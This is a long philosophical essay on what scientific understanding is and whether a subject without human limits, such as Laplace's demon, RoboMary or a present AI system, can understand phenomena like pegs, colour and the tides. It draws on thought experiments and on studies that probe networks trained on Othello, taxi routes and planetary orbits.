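This requires the demon to know the laws. Suppose it had only a complete record of every event that ever happens. The record would be like LOOK-UP, the stored list of falls, extended to the whole universe. It would have no entry for a path that no comet took, so nobody could use it alone to answer a what-if question. A complete description can be enough for understanding only if it includes the laws, or something else from which a reader can work out what would have happened.

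The demon must also interpret the question. Suppose somebody asks what the pressure of the helium would be if its container were half the size. The list of positions and velocities doesn't include pressure or containers, so the demon has to work out which atoms make up the container and what halving it would involve. Many different arrangements of atoms would count as the same gas in half the space, and the question doesn't specify one. The pressure doubles in nearly all of them, but not in a few freak cases, such as when every atom happens to be moving parallel to the same pair of walls. To give the ordinary answer, the demon must see that the question is about the typical case, so it needs the ideas of pressure and volume as well as the positions of atoms.

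Specifying the new position of every atom would avoid this problem, but no human could do that. So the claim that the demon can answer every what-if question people ask assumes that it has, or can form, the concepts people use to ask them.

### The square peg and the round hole

The argument against the demon is that its calculations may obscure the facts that explain a phenomenon. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a well-known example in 1975, which *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) describes and then criticizes. A board has a round hole one inch in diameter and a square hole one inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through the square hole but not the round one.

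Geometry explains why the peg passes through the square hole but not the round one. The peg is narrower than the square hole, but the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is more than the diameter of the round hole. We can use the same reasoning to answer what-if questions. A steel peg of the same size would not fit through the round hole either, while a peg with sides of 0.7 inches would pass through both holes, since its diagonal is just under an inch. This explanation assumes only that the peg and the board are rigid.

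A wooden peg of this size contains roughly as many atoms as the mole of helium. The demon could calculate the path of each atom and predict that the peg would stop at the round hole. Putnam thought this calculation was either a terrible explanation or not an explanation at all, and the distinction mattered little to him. The calculation includes a lot of irrelevant detail and applies only to that peg, whereas a good explanation would still hold if small things were different.

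Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. It would be a mistake to say that the peg stuck because it was green, since its colour plays no part in stopping it, but the atoms do stop it. Similarly, researchers studying why smoking causes cancer look for the particular chemicals responsible. If different cigarettes contained different carcinogens, the chemistry would still explain why smokers fall ill, even if some smokers didn't want the details. Ross, another philosopher of science, objects that Sober leaves out important aspects of cases where many different mechanisms produce the same result, and that such cases in biology do create problems for explanations in terms of small parts.

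Sober seems right that the calculation is an explanation of some kind, but a subject could have it and still not understand why the peg stuck. If the demon had followed every atom in the wooden peg but had no idea whether a steel one would pass, it would be missing something a carpenter knows. It could find out by doing the calculation for a steel peg, then for plastic and glass ones. But to know what the carpenter knows, it would also have to notice that the result depends on the peg's size and shape and not on its material.

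### Dennett's Martians

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) applies a similar argument to human behaviour. Following a suggestion by Robert Nozick, he imagines Martians who are super-physicists of the kind Laplace described. Where people see brokers, bids and orders on Wall Street, the Martians see swarms of particles. They can predict days ahead what ink marks will record the closing share prices, without needing to think of anybody as wanting or believing anything.

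When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict the exact movements of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he or someone else could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that if the Martians don't see this, they miss something perfectly objective. He compares them to a person who knows one spark plug in every detail but doesn't realize that different devices could do its job in the engine.

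He then has a Martian compete with a human at predicting events. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating an extraordinary number of interactions, including those that will slow the car at a junction five miles away and so prevent a crash. The human succeeds without these calculations, which looks like magic to the Martian.

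Dennett points out a serious flaw in this story. A Martian who bets against a human already treats its opponent as someone who has beliefs and wants to win. Dennett concludes that the Martians might not apply the idea of belief to us, but they must have the idea, because beings who theorize and communicate must think of themselves and one another as having beliefs and desires.

The case against Laplace's demon has the same flaw. Finding out whether the demon understands the stock market would require asking it about orders and prices. If it could answer, it would already have the concepts it was supposed to lack, and otherwise it would fail an ordinary test of understanding.

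### When is a pattern real?

People who say that the demon misses a pattern need a reason to think the pattern is real and not just a convenience for slow human minds. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a test based on the mathematics of information. A sender can always describe a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time, using 900 binary digits. The picture contains a real pattern if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", and is random otherwise.

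Suppose the picture has ten rows of ninety dots, each row alternating ten black dots with ten white, but nine dots are the wrong colour. The sender can state the rule and list the nine exceptions. Specifying one dot out of 900 takes ten binary digits, so the exceptions take 90 digits and the rule adds a little more. That is far less than the 900 digits needed to give every dot's colour separately. The saving shrinks as the number of wrong dots rises, and if every dot's colour is random, there is on average no saving.

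On this test, a pattern exists regardless of who observes it, but some observers can find it and others can't. Most people would see the stripes at a glance in the picture but not in a long string of digits that encoded the same dots. Dennett notes that expert chess players can take in a board from a real game almost instantly and reproduce it from memory, but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that people miss. Dennett's account therefore fits well with subject-relativity.

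Dennett also describes a world in which we can make the demon's predictions ourselves. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbours on is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. These are the only laws, so anyone who knows the state of the grid can calculate the next state with certainty, and each later state in the same way.

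One arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who doesn't recognize gliders can still find out where those cells will be after 400 steps by applying the rule 400 times. Someone who does recognize them can say immediately that the glider will have moved 100 cells along the diagonal, if nothing gets in its way. The first person would have to repeat the whole calculation to find out whether switching on a single cell far from the glider's path would make a difference. The second can say that it wouldn't, because a lone cell turns off at the next step.

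Recognizing a higher-level pattern can enormously reduce the computation needed to make a prediction. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough pattern in the Game of Life can work as a general-purpose computer. William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, or a screen about three kilometres wide. If the computer were running a chess program, an observer who realized this could often predict what it would do next by looking for the best chess move, while one who didn't would have to update trillions of cells over and over.

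In the Game of Life, a subject can therefore have all the laws and all the data, calculate flawlessly, and still not notice the glider. But nothing in Laplace's text suggests that the demon would overlook such patterns. People who deny that the demon understands are adding the limitation that it only calculates each state from the previous one and never compares the results.

A later account by Martínez and a co-author, in the same tradition as Dennett's, bases its test for real patterns on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce the data. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can calculate this length for every set of data. So if the demon is just a very fast computer, it may be unable to find every pattern even when it has all the data.

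### Does an unlimited mind need to compress?

Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as Compression* (2019) that understanding something means holding information about it in compressed form and being able to unpack it when needed. On this account, one person understands a thing better than another if she can generate more useful and accurate information about it from a smaller representation.

Wilkenfeld describes a fellow graduate student who prepared for a logic exam by memorizing a long proof. If he had forgotten one step, even a fairly trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers much less of the proof, perhaps only its general strategy and the rules of the system, but can rebuild the rest. The student understood the proof less than the logician, even though he may well have had more of it in his head during the exam.

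Compression helps people because they forget things and think slowly. More importantly, Wilkenfeld argues, it prevents overfitting, the mistake of treating accidents in the data as part of the pattern. Suppose 22 measurements lie roughly along a simple curve, but each is slightly off because of measurement error. A complicated curve with many bends will fit them more closely, but it will usually predict the next measurement worse, because the errors partly determined its shape. Wilkenfeld accepts the awkward consequence that the complicated curve can provide more understanding for someone who wants to understand only those 22 measurements.

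The demon seems to be in much the same position with respect to the actual world. It makes no measurement errors and has no further data to predict, and it doesn't need to save memory. Both reasons for compressing information are therefore gone, at least until somebody asks what would have happened if something had been different. No data about the actual world record that, so the demon relies on the laws of nature to answer. Those laws are already a huge compression, because together with the state of the world at one instant they replace a record of the whole of history. Laplace's demon has therefore compressed time, but it still describes the gas atom by atom.

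Wilkenfeld applies the account only to persons and accepts that human limits help to determine what counts as understanding. Someone with an excellent memory can still understand, because a mind can store both the long version of some information and a short version from which to derive it. For example, Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table by heart up to twelve and also knows how to derive it from addition. Wilkenfeld suggests in a footnote that even God, whose mind is unlimited, can understand things in this way, by having the short version as well as the long one.

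Compression alone isn't enough for understanding. Compressing a physics textbook into a smaller file doesn't give anyone a better understanding of physics. Wilkenfeld handles cases like this by requiring that the compressed information be useful to a person. A later proposal, *Compressing Graphs*, combines compression with structure by modeling what a person understands as a network of connected points that can also be compressed.

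Two imagined demons help test whether understanding requires compression. The first knows the geometry of pegs and holes. The second lacks this shortcut, but when asked whether the peg's material matters, it instantly calculates what would happen with every rigid material, finds that the result is always the same, and answers correctly. It can also say which changes in size would let the peg through. A model-based account can distinguish these demons, as it could distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION. On an ability-based account that counts only the answers, compression matters only for subjects who couldn't answer correctly without it.

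The second demon can find out which differences matter, and that seems more important than the length of its descriptions. A carpenter learns that material is irrelevant by forming a simple idea of size and shape, because no person could check every case. The demon could learn the same thing by checking every case. If it can also understand the questions, it is reasonable to say that it understands the peg, though by a method that would be useless to us. This conclusion assumes that there is more than one way to understand something, which the argument for subject-relativity allows. It does not extend to a demon that can only predict, which would know that the peg will stick but could not explain why any better than the child with the faulty wiring could.

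### Mary and the colour red

Conscious experience is a harder case than pegs or gases because it involves a point of view, and even a subject who knew everything science could discover about it might still be missing something. Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) gives the best-known example. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television, but she has never seen a colour. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

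Jackson argued that at that moment Mary learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical, and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false. Jackson later abandoned this conclusion, but philosophers still argue about the example.

Even before she leaves, Mary understands a great deal about colour vision. She can explain how the cones in the eye respond to different wavelengths of light and predict which colours a person missing one type of cone would confuse. She would answer such questions better than any eye specialist. If her understanding is incomplete, the one aspect she is missing is how red looks to someone who sees it.

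If Jackson's original argument is right, Mary lacks a relevant fact, so her physical description was incomplete. Laplace's demon would lack that fact too if it knew only about bodies and forces. This would count against physicalism, but it would not show that two subjects with the same complete description can differ in understanding. Other cases would be needed to show that understanding depends on the subject.

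David Lewis noticed a difficulty with this answer in *What Experience Teaches* (1988). Lessons about physics can't teach Mary what red is like, and neither can lessons about anything else. If somebody discovered non-physical facts about colour and printed them in a book, she could read it in her room and still not know what red is like. So if she is missing a fact, it must be one that can't be put into words for someone who has never seen colour. People who have seen red can grasp it because they can recall the experience. Whether a description could provide this fact would then depend on the reader's past experience, which brings subject-relativity back.

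Lewis thought that Mary lacks no facts. Developing an idea of Laurence Nemirow's, he held that knowing what red is like consists of abilities to remember, imagine and recognize the experience. Someone can know every fact about cycling and still fall off a bicycle, and when she learns to ride, she doesn't discover a new fact about bicycles. Similarly, Mary gains these abilities when she sees red. On this view, her description was complete, but she couldn't get the abilities from it.

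This would be subject-relativity of a sort, because a reader who had seen red would have abilities that Mary lacked. But the argument for subject-relativity relied on different abilities, namely explaining a phenomenon and answering what-if questions. Mary can already predict what people would do and say if the light changed. Her case supports subject-relativity about understanding only if being able to imagine red is part of understanding colour vision.

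Earl Conee and others doubt Lewis's claim that what Mary gains is a set of abilities. A person with no visual imagination could know what red is like while staring at a ripe tomato, even if she could never picture the color afterwards. Conee concludes that Mary becomes acquainted with the experience, which is neither learning a new fact nor gaining an ability.

Dennett rejects the assumption that Mary would learn anything. He thinks people who feel sure she would are imagining someone who knows a great deal about colour rather than everything. In his version of the story, Mary's captors try to trick her by making a blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow objects would affect her nervous system, and she notices which of those effects the banana has.

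Dennett's later essay *What RoboMary Knows* replaces Mary with a robot. RoboMary belongs to a type of robot that normally sees in colour, but her makers have fitted her with black-and-white cameras. She learns every physical fact about how robots of her type process colour. In the harder version of the story, her makers have also locked the part of her system that represents colours, so she cannot simply switch it on. RoboMary builds a complete model of an unlocked robot like herself and calculates what state it would enter on seeing a ripe tomato. She then adjusts her own state until it matches. She is now in the same state as a robot that has just seen a tomato, although her cameras have never registered colour. Dennett concludes that when she finally gets colour cameras, nothing about red will surprise her.

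Critics object that RoboMary learns what red is like by using the description to change herself, not by working it out from the description. This is a fair objection to the claim that physical facts logically imply what an experience is like, but it matters less for the question of who can use a complete description. A human Mary could read the same instructions, but she couldn't set billions of nerve cells to the states they specify. If RoboMary does end up knowing what red is like, the two have the same facts but differ in their ability to put themselves into a state they can describe. The same complete description would then be enough for the robot but not for the woman, as subject-relativity predicts.

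That result depends on whether RoboMary has experiences at all. Someone who thinks that no robot is conscious will say that she has copied the effects of seeing red without learning what seeing red is like. Dennett's story cannot settle this disagreement, because he assumes in it that a robot in the right state would have whatever experiences a person has.

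## What would an AI system need in order to understand?

Suppose an oceanographer wants to know whether an AI system understands the tides. If she holds an ability-based account, she should ask it to explain them and test it on unfamiliar cases. If she holds a model-based account, she should look inside it for a representation of how the tides depend on the Moon, the Sun and the Earth's rotation, and check that the system uses this representation to produce its answers. Some philosophers think a machine could pass both tests and still not understand, because it would have no conscious experience, no contact with real seas or no goals of its own.

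### A test made of questions

Barman and colleagues, whose team includes de Regt, designed a test for people who hold an ability-based account. They reject the common argument that a language model cannot understand because it only guesses the next word. That describes a mechanism, and they see no reason why only one kind of mechanism should produce understanding. In their framework, an agent scientifically understands a phenomenon to the extent that it meets three conditions:

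1. It has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon.
2. It can generate explanations of the phenomenon that are internally consistent and agree with the observations.
3. It can correctly infer how the phenomenon would differ in a broad range of relevant circumstances.

An agent in this sense is anything that is partly autonomous, interacts with its surroundings, and adapts to them. It doesn't need intentions or free will, so a student, an AI system, and a student using an AI system could all take the same test.

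Each condition has its own kind of question. What-questions ask for facts, which the agent may remember or look up. Why-questions ask for explanations. Some simply ask why something is so, while others ask why one thing happened rather than another, or why two things are alike, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. What-if questions may change a quantity within the system, for example the stiffness of a spring with a weight on it, or bring in something from outside, for example by breaking the spring. A short test on the tides might look like this:

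| Kind | Question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | How long is it from one high tide to the next on most coasts? | About 12 hours and 25 minutes. |
| Why | Why do most coasts have two high tides a day rather than one? | The Moon pulls the near side of the Earth harder than the centre, and the centre harder than the far side. This stretches the sea into two bulges. |
| Why | Why does the Moon raise bigger tides than the Sun, which pulls the Earth nearly 180 times as hard? | Tides depend on how much the pull differs across the Earth, and the Moon's differs more because it is so near. |
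| Why | Why do new moon and full moon both bring unusually large tides? | The Sun, Earth and Moon are roughly in line both times, so the Sun and Moon stretch the sea in the same direction. |
| What if | What if the Moon were twice as far away? | Its tides would shrink to about an eighth, and the Sun's would be larger. |
| What if | What if the Earth always kept the same face to the Moon? | The Moon's bulges would stay in place, and most of the remaining rise and fall would come from the Sun. |

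The question about a more distant Moon is a good one because a wrong answer is informative. The Moon pulls each kilogram of water with a force of GM/d², where G is a constant, M is the Moon's mass and d is its distance. The difference between its pull on the near side of the Earth and its pull on the centre is roughly

2GMR/d³

where R is the Earth's radius. Doubling d therefore divides the tides by eight. A system that knows only that gravity weakens with the square of the distance will probably say four.

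Barman and colleagues want experts in each field to write the questions, and they recommend keeping the answers off the internet. One reviewer suggested that what-if questions alone would be enough. Barman and colleagues replied that a system that can explain a phenomenon but not reason about changes to it would score no better on such a test than a system that can do neither. They also propose including questions that nobody can answer yet. If later research confirmed a system's answers, that would suggest the system had understood something before any human did.

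The score depends on how many questions the agent gets right and how much each one counts. Suppose there are ten questions of each kind. System A correctly answers ten what-questions, eight why-questions and three what-if questions, and system B answers six, six and seven. If every question counts the same, A scores 21 and B scores 19. If what-if questions count triple, A scores 27 and B scores 33. Two examiners who weight the questions differently could therefore agree about every answer but disagree about which system understands the tides better.

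In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart objects to requiring that a system represent the phenomenon. Several philosophers deny that the algorithms scientists use represent anything, and it isn't clear that a behavioural test could reveal what an AI system represents. But Barman and colleagues test this condition only with what-questions, which a system could answer from a database, so in practice they require only access to information. Someone who holds a model-based account would also require the system to use its representation to answer the why- and what-if questions.

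### De Regt's doubts

De Regt himself is unsure what a high score would show. In a November 2025 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 225 Henk De Regt*), he said he was "still hesitant to say that it's real understanding".

One reason is that the test leaves out a crucial part of his own account, the requirement that an explanation rest on an intelligible theory. A system might answer every question about the tides from many separate regularities, without a theory of gravity. De Regt left open whether AI systems have theories in some form. He mentioned the philosopher Florian Boge's suggestion that neural networks may lack concepts but have "functional concept proxies", which serve the same function. He thought something similar might be true of theories.

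Examiners could test whether a system has a theory by asking about other phenomena the theory covers. Jupiter's moon Io, for example, is hot inside because its distance from Jupiter varies, so Jupiter's gravity stretches it by varying amounts and the flexing heats the rock. Someone who explains the tides by differences in gravity can follow this easily and could apply the same reasoning to a moon invented for the test. A system that did well on the tides but badly on the invented moon would probably lack a general theory of tidal forces.

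De Regt's other reason is that he thinks of science as a human practice. When he wrote his book, he had in mind only human scientists, with their cognitive limitations, working in a particular historical period. He admitted that this view might exclude artificial understanding almost by definition. The view correctly describes who has done science so far, but it gives no reason why only humans could do it. He also wondered whether the question of artificial understanding was so interesting, since it may matter more how scientists can work with machines and whether they find the output intelligible.

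The philosopher Sven Delarivière argues that artificial systems can be epistemic subjects. He and Bart Van Kerkhove identify understanding with having enough of the abilities that the context calls for. In Delarivière's view, critics who say that humans grasp meaning while computers only pretend to are pointing to a difference in constitution without explaining why it matters. Someone could deny understanding to another species in the same way. If understanding consists in abilities, a critic of machine mathematics has to name something that mathematicians can do and the machine can't, and persuade mathematicians that it is valuable. This is a fair demand, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that understanding involves more than performance.

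### Does understanding require consciousness?

The most famous argument that a program cannot produce understanding comes from *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and the person follows the instructions to choose which characters to pass back. The replies make such good sense that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room understands none of the Chinese.

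The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes two conclusions that Searle draws. The narrow conclusion is that a programmed computer may appear to understand language but cannot really understand it, because computers manipulate symbols by their form and have no access to their meaning. The broad conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

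The usual reply is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if the person doesn't. Searle, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, ridiculed the idea that a person who doesn't understand Chinese might do so in conjunction with "bits of paper". He also argued that the person could do the whole process in his head and still not understand a word.

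John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was not persuaded by Searle's argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he calls the person Mr. Hyde and the process that Hyde carries out Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. But McCarthy argues that Jekyll may understand it if he meets certain other conditions for understanding, even though the two share a body.

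McCarthy's distinction also applies to understanding a phenomenon. Suppose the person in the room is an oceanographer, and somebody asks in Chinese what would happen to the tides if the Moon were twice as far away. She knows the answer but doesn't know that anyone has asked. If she passes out a correct reply, she didn't use her knowledge of the tides to produce it. Either whoever wrote the instructions included an answer to that question, or the process worked it out. What the oceanographer understands about Chinese or the tides therefore tells us very little about what the process understands. This is a weakness in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that the process understands anything.

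Searle's argument is about meaning, but some of its appeal may come from consciousness. Chen and colleagues suggest that people credit a Chinese speaker with understanding partly because the speaker's experience differs from that of the person in the room. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, makes experience central to grasp. Someone who sees no colours may believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping it. Bourget argues that what this person lacks is more plausibly a conscious experience than a set of inferences they could draw. A later chapter, *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*, gives another example. Everyone knows that life is short, but few people fully grasp it, and those who do may reconsider how to spend their time. If grasp consists in conscious experience, a system without experience cannot grasp anything, even if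 it reasons well.

The tomato example raises the same difficulty as Mary and her black-and-white room, because the belief is about a colour. The other example involves a change in what people do and think, so someone who explains grasp by inferences could account for it too. We can't learn much from either example about understanding the tides. Chen and colleagues give a more relevant one. A person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but seeing a bowling ball beside a peppercorn seems to give her a much deeper understanding of this. They mention that such imagining may provide a kind of understanding that nonconscious beings cannot have.

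It may also just be a technique that people need because they have little feel for numbers like 1,300,000. The image helps them answer further questions, such as how far apart the two objects should be (about 23 metres). A computer can work that out without picturing anything.

Consciousness has a better claim to be necessary when the phenomenon is itself an experience, such as grief or love. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter "You don't know what love is" means that the girl hasn't experienced love, even if she knows the word. But Chen and colleagues point out that experience might be needed only as a cause of understanding. Perhaps nobody can form the right representation of love without having loved, but the understanding consists of the representation itself. In that case, a machine that acquired the representation another way, as RoboMary did with red, would also understand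 love.

Researchers have no widely accepted way to measure conscious experience. If all understanding requires it, then for now no test could establish that a machine understands even the tides. The requirement might still be correct, but the examples that support it are mostly about colours and feelings.

### The right connection to the world

Some philosophers require a causal connection between a system and what it understands. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". That number is connected to strawberries only because the training pictures for class 949 showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries.

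A person can talk about Napoleon because a long chain of speakers and writers connects her to him. Some argue that language models belong to such chains too, because people in those chains wrote the text the models trained on. Others reply that a system must also have senses and act in the world, or intend to communicate something. For example, in Stuart's view, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, is not aware of what a protein is because its symbols have no connection to real objects.

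AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, so there is a causal route from real proteins to its predictions. The dispute is about whether this is the right kind of route. The route doesn't have to be direct, since someone who has never seen the sea can learn to understand the tides from books and tables.

A system's causal history may determine what it understands but not how well. In another example from Chen and colleagues, an AI therapist has come to know a patient called Alex through many conversations. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that the same conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. The therapist would answer questions about the second Alex just as well, so its history doesn't give it a better grasp of anything, even if people may be tempted to say that it understands only the first.

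Mathematics is a problem for any general requirement that a system be causally connected to what it understands. Prime numbers don't cause anything, so mathematicians have no causal connection to them, yet they understand a good deal about them. Chen and colleagues know of no philosopher who has developed causal history into a general account of understanding. Losing contact with the world can also damage performance. When developers repeatedly train models on text that other models have produced, the models eventually fail, a problem known as model collapse. An ordinary test of abilities would detect this without anyone examining the system's past.

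### Goals, effort and praise

Stuart argues that understanding requires skills, not just abilities. A person with excellent eyesight sees more detail than someone with slightly weaker eyesight, but doesn't understand more as a result. A radiologist who has learned to see tumours in X-rays does understand something. She developed her skill through deliberate practice and has some control over how she uses it.

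On Stuart's account, an agent has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if it has the skills to manipulate the system, or parts of it, robustly and successfully to achieve its goals, and is responsible, in a way that deserves praise, for having gained those skills. The system can be a physical thing or a set of ideas. A skilled pianist understands what can be done with a piano, and a skilled physicist understands what can be done with the concepts of quantum mechanics. Stuart adds that explaining a phenomenon often requires pragmatic understanding, because grasping an explanation is a skill.

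An agent is responsible for something only if it is aware of the consequences of its actions and has control over them. Stuart assumes that current and near-future AI systems cannot bear responsibility, describing this as the majority view among philosophers of AI, and doesn't try to prove that the systems lack awareness and control. It follows that they cannot have pragmatic understanding, or any other kind that depends on it. They can still increase people's understanding. A hammer adds to the power of a carpenter's arm, and a carpenter who learns to use it well gains new skills with both the hammer and the wood. Similarly, a scientist who learns to use an AI system can gain skills with the system and with the phenomenon she is studying.

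The requirement that understanding be praiseworthy is the hardest part of this account to accept. A prodigy who picks up the theory of the tides in an afternoon deserves less praise than a student who struggled with it for a year, but she may explain the tides better. Stuart allows for an unpraiseworthy kind of understanding in easy cases, such as an adult learning a new traffic sign, and calls it deviant. But the theory of the tides isn't easy, and the prodigy's understanding doesn't look deviant. Praise seems to depend on how hard someone worked to understand. A machine that bears no responsibility might therefore understand something without deserving credit for it.

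Goals more plausibly matter for gaining understanding. Someone who wants to know why the tides vary will notice gaps in her explanation and try to fill them, while a system that only responds to questions may never find those gaps. But goals don't seem necessary for keeping understanding once it is gained. Stuart says that a chef who always orders takeaway is still an able chef. Likewise, an oceanographer who lost all interest in the sea would still understand the tides.

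### Which system is the subject?

Searle and his critics disagree partly because he asks whether the person in the room understands, while they ask whether the whole system does. Questions about AI understanding are ambiguous in the same way. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which such a question can be asked: a whole class of systems, such as large language models; one trained model; a trained model with access to tools, databases or human instructions; and a combination of people and machines considered as a single subject.

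Suppose a language model predicts that the Moon's tides would shrink to a quarter if the Moon were twice as far away. An oceanographer tells it to consider how the pull differs across the Earth, and it corrects its answer to an eighth. Together they got the right answer, but she supplied the important step. To find out what the model contributes, an examiner could replace her with someone who knows nothing about tides. If the answers remained correct, the model would deserve the credit. The examiner could also test how much a calculator or an internet connection matters by taking it away.

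Commercial AI products can make this harder. A product that looks like one model may send each question to one of several models, so an outsider may be able to judge only the product as a whole.

Stuart accepts that a laboratory using AlphaFold has some pragmatic understanding of protein folding. AlphaFold contributes abilities that no human has, and the scientists contribute skills and take responsibility for the results. We could spread the credit for this understanding over the people and their instruments, or we could treat the laboratory as a subject in its own right, much as a court can convict a company of a crime. Stuart regards the metaphysics of the second option as controversial. Neither description implies that any particular scientist in the laboratory understands why a protein folds as it does.

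### Does a thermostat understand?

A critic may object that subject-relativity makes understanding trivial. A thermostat can do little, but within its limits it regulates room temperature perfectly well. If understanding depends on the subject's capacities, the thermostat would understand room temperature relative to its capacities, just as a physicist does relative to hers.

This objection rests on the assumption that a subject's capacities set the standard for understanding. In the argument for subject-relativity, they determine only which means are enough to meet it. A gecko can climb a smooth wall with its feet and a person needs a ladder, but both have to reach the top. A dog that jumps as high as it can and falls short hasn't climbed the wall, even relative to its own capacities.

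To understand room temperature, a subject must likewise be able to explain it and answer what-if questions about it correctly. The thermostat above the television in Hempel's example could do neither. A subject that understood the situation could work out where the warm air was coming from and what would happen if someone moved the television.

Barman and colleagues recommend adapting the form of a test to the agent, so that people might answer multiple-choice questions and language models might respond in a chat. A thermostat should therefore not fail just because it can't talk, but it would fail any form of test because it can only compare one temperature with a setting.

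The standard for understanding varies with the setting because it depends on the purpose of the question, so it can be the same for a person and a machine in the same job. If we lowered the standard for a system because it is only a machine, we would have to count a thermostat as understanding too.

Stuart considers dropping the requirement of responsibility so that machines could count as understanding. But calculators, telescopes and particle colliders already have abilities far beyond ours, and it seems wrong to credit them with any achievement. A simpler reason to exclude them is that they cannot explain phenomena. A telescope cannot explain anything it shows, and a calculator can work out that two cubed is eight, but somebody else has to know that the tides depend on the cube of the distance.

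The tide-predicting machine that Lord Kelvin designed in the 1870s is a harder case. It used wheels and pulleys to add together regular rises and falls of different lengths, and it could draw a year's tides for a port far faster than a person could calculate them. Its settings came from past records of the tides at that port. To find out what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away, an operator would have to understand the tides herself well enough to work out new settings. In a test like the one above, the machine would earn some marks for predicting the time and height of high tide, but none for explaining why it happens.

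## Do present AI systems understand anything?

Kelvin chose what each wheel of his tide-predicting machine stood for, but nobody chooses what the numbers inside a neural network stand for. They start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network's outputs match the training examples. If anything inside the trained network corresponds to the phenomenon, researchers have to find it afterwards. They can also test the network on new cases without looking inside it.

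### A board game and a street map

One of the best-known studies of what happens inside a network used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a legal move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It still learned to predict legal moves with very high accuracy.

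The researchers then trained a small separate program, called a probe, to read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. The best probes got about 98 per cent of squares right. Probes for an untrained network failed, so this information must have come from training. Li and colleagues also altered the activity until the probe's output showed a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. On a model-based account, this is good evidence of understanding, because the network represents the board and uses the representation.

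A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa and others found evidence against understanding. They trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and it almost always proposed turns that a driver could really make. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, they found impossible streets, including some that would have had to pass over others. Many of its routes also failed when the researchers forced a detour. Handling a detour means answering a what-if question about the city, so the network also did badly on an ability-based account of understanding.

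### Kepler or Newton?

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Astronomers could then predict the planets' positions very accurately, but they couldn't explain why the orbits had that shape. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also covers falling stones and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also have learned the law that explains them.

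They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems outside its training data. When predicting one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that simply repeats the planet's last position.

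Kepler also predicted orbits well without Newton's laws, so the network's accurate predictions could not show that it had learned them. In Newton's physics, where a planet goes next depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues therefore made 100 small data sets in which the correct answers were simple functions of the state. They trained a copy of the network briefly on each set and examined its answers for cases missing from that set. A system that works from the state should give similar answers for planets in similar states. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

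They also asked for the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1 per cent of the correct values for our own solar system, the network still predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. From five samples it produced five different formulas. One was

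F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which makes no physical sense. Neither this formula nor two of the others contains the distance, so they imply that a planet twice as far from its star would feel the same force, when in fact it would feel a quarter of it. The search program was capable of finding the right answer. When it analysed the predictions of a simple program with access to the true state, it recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

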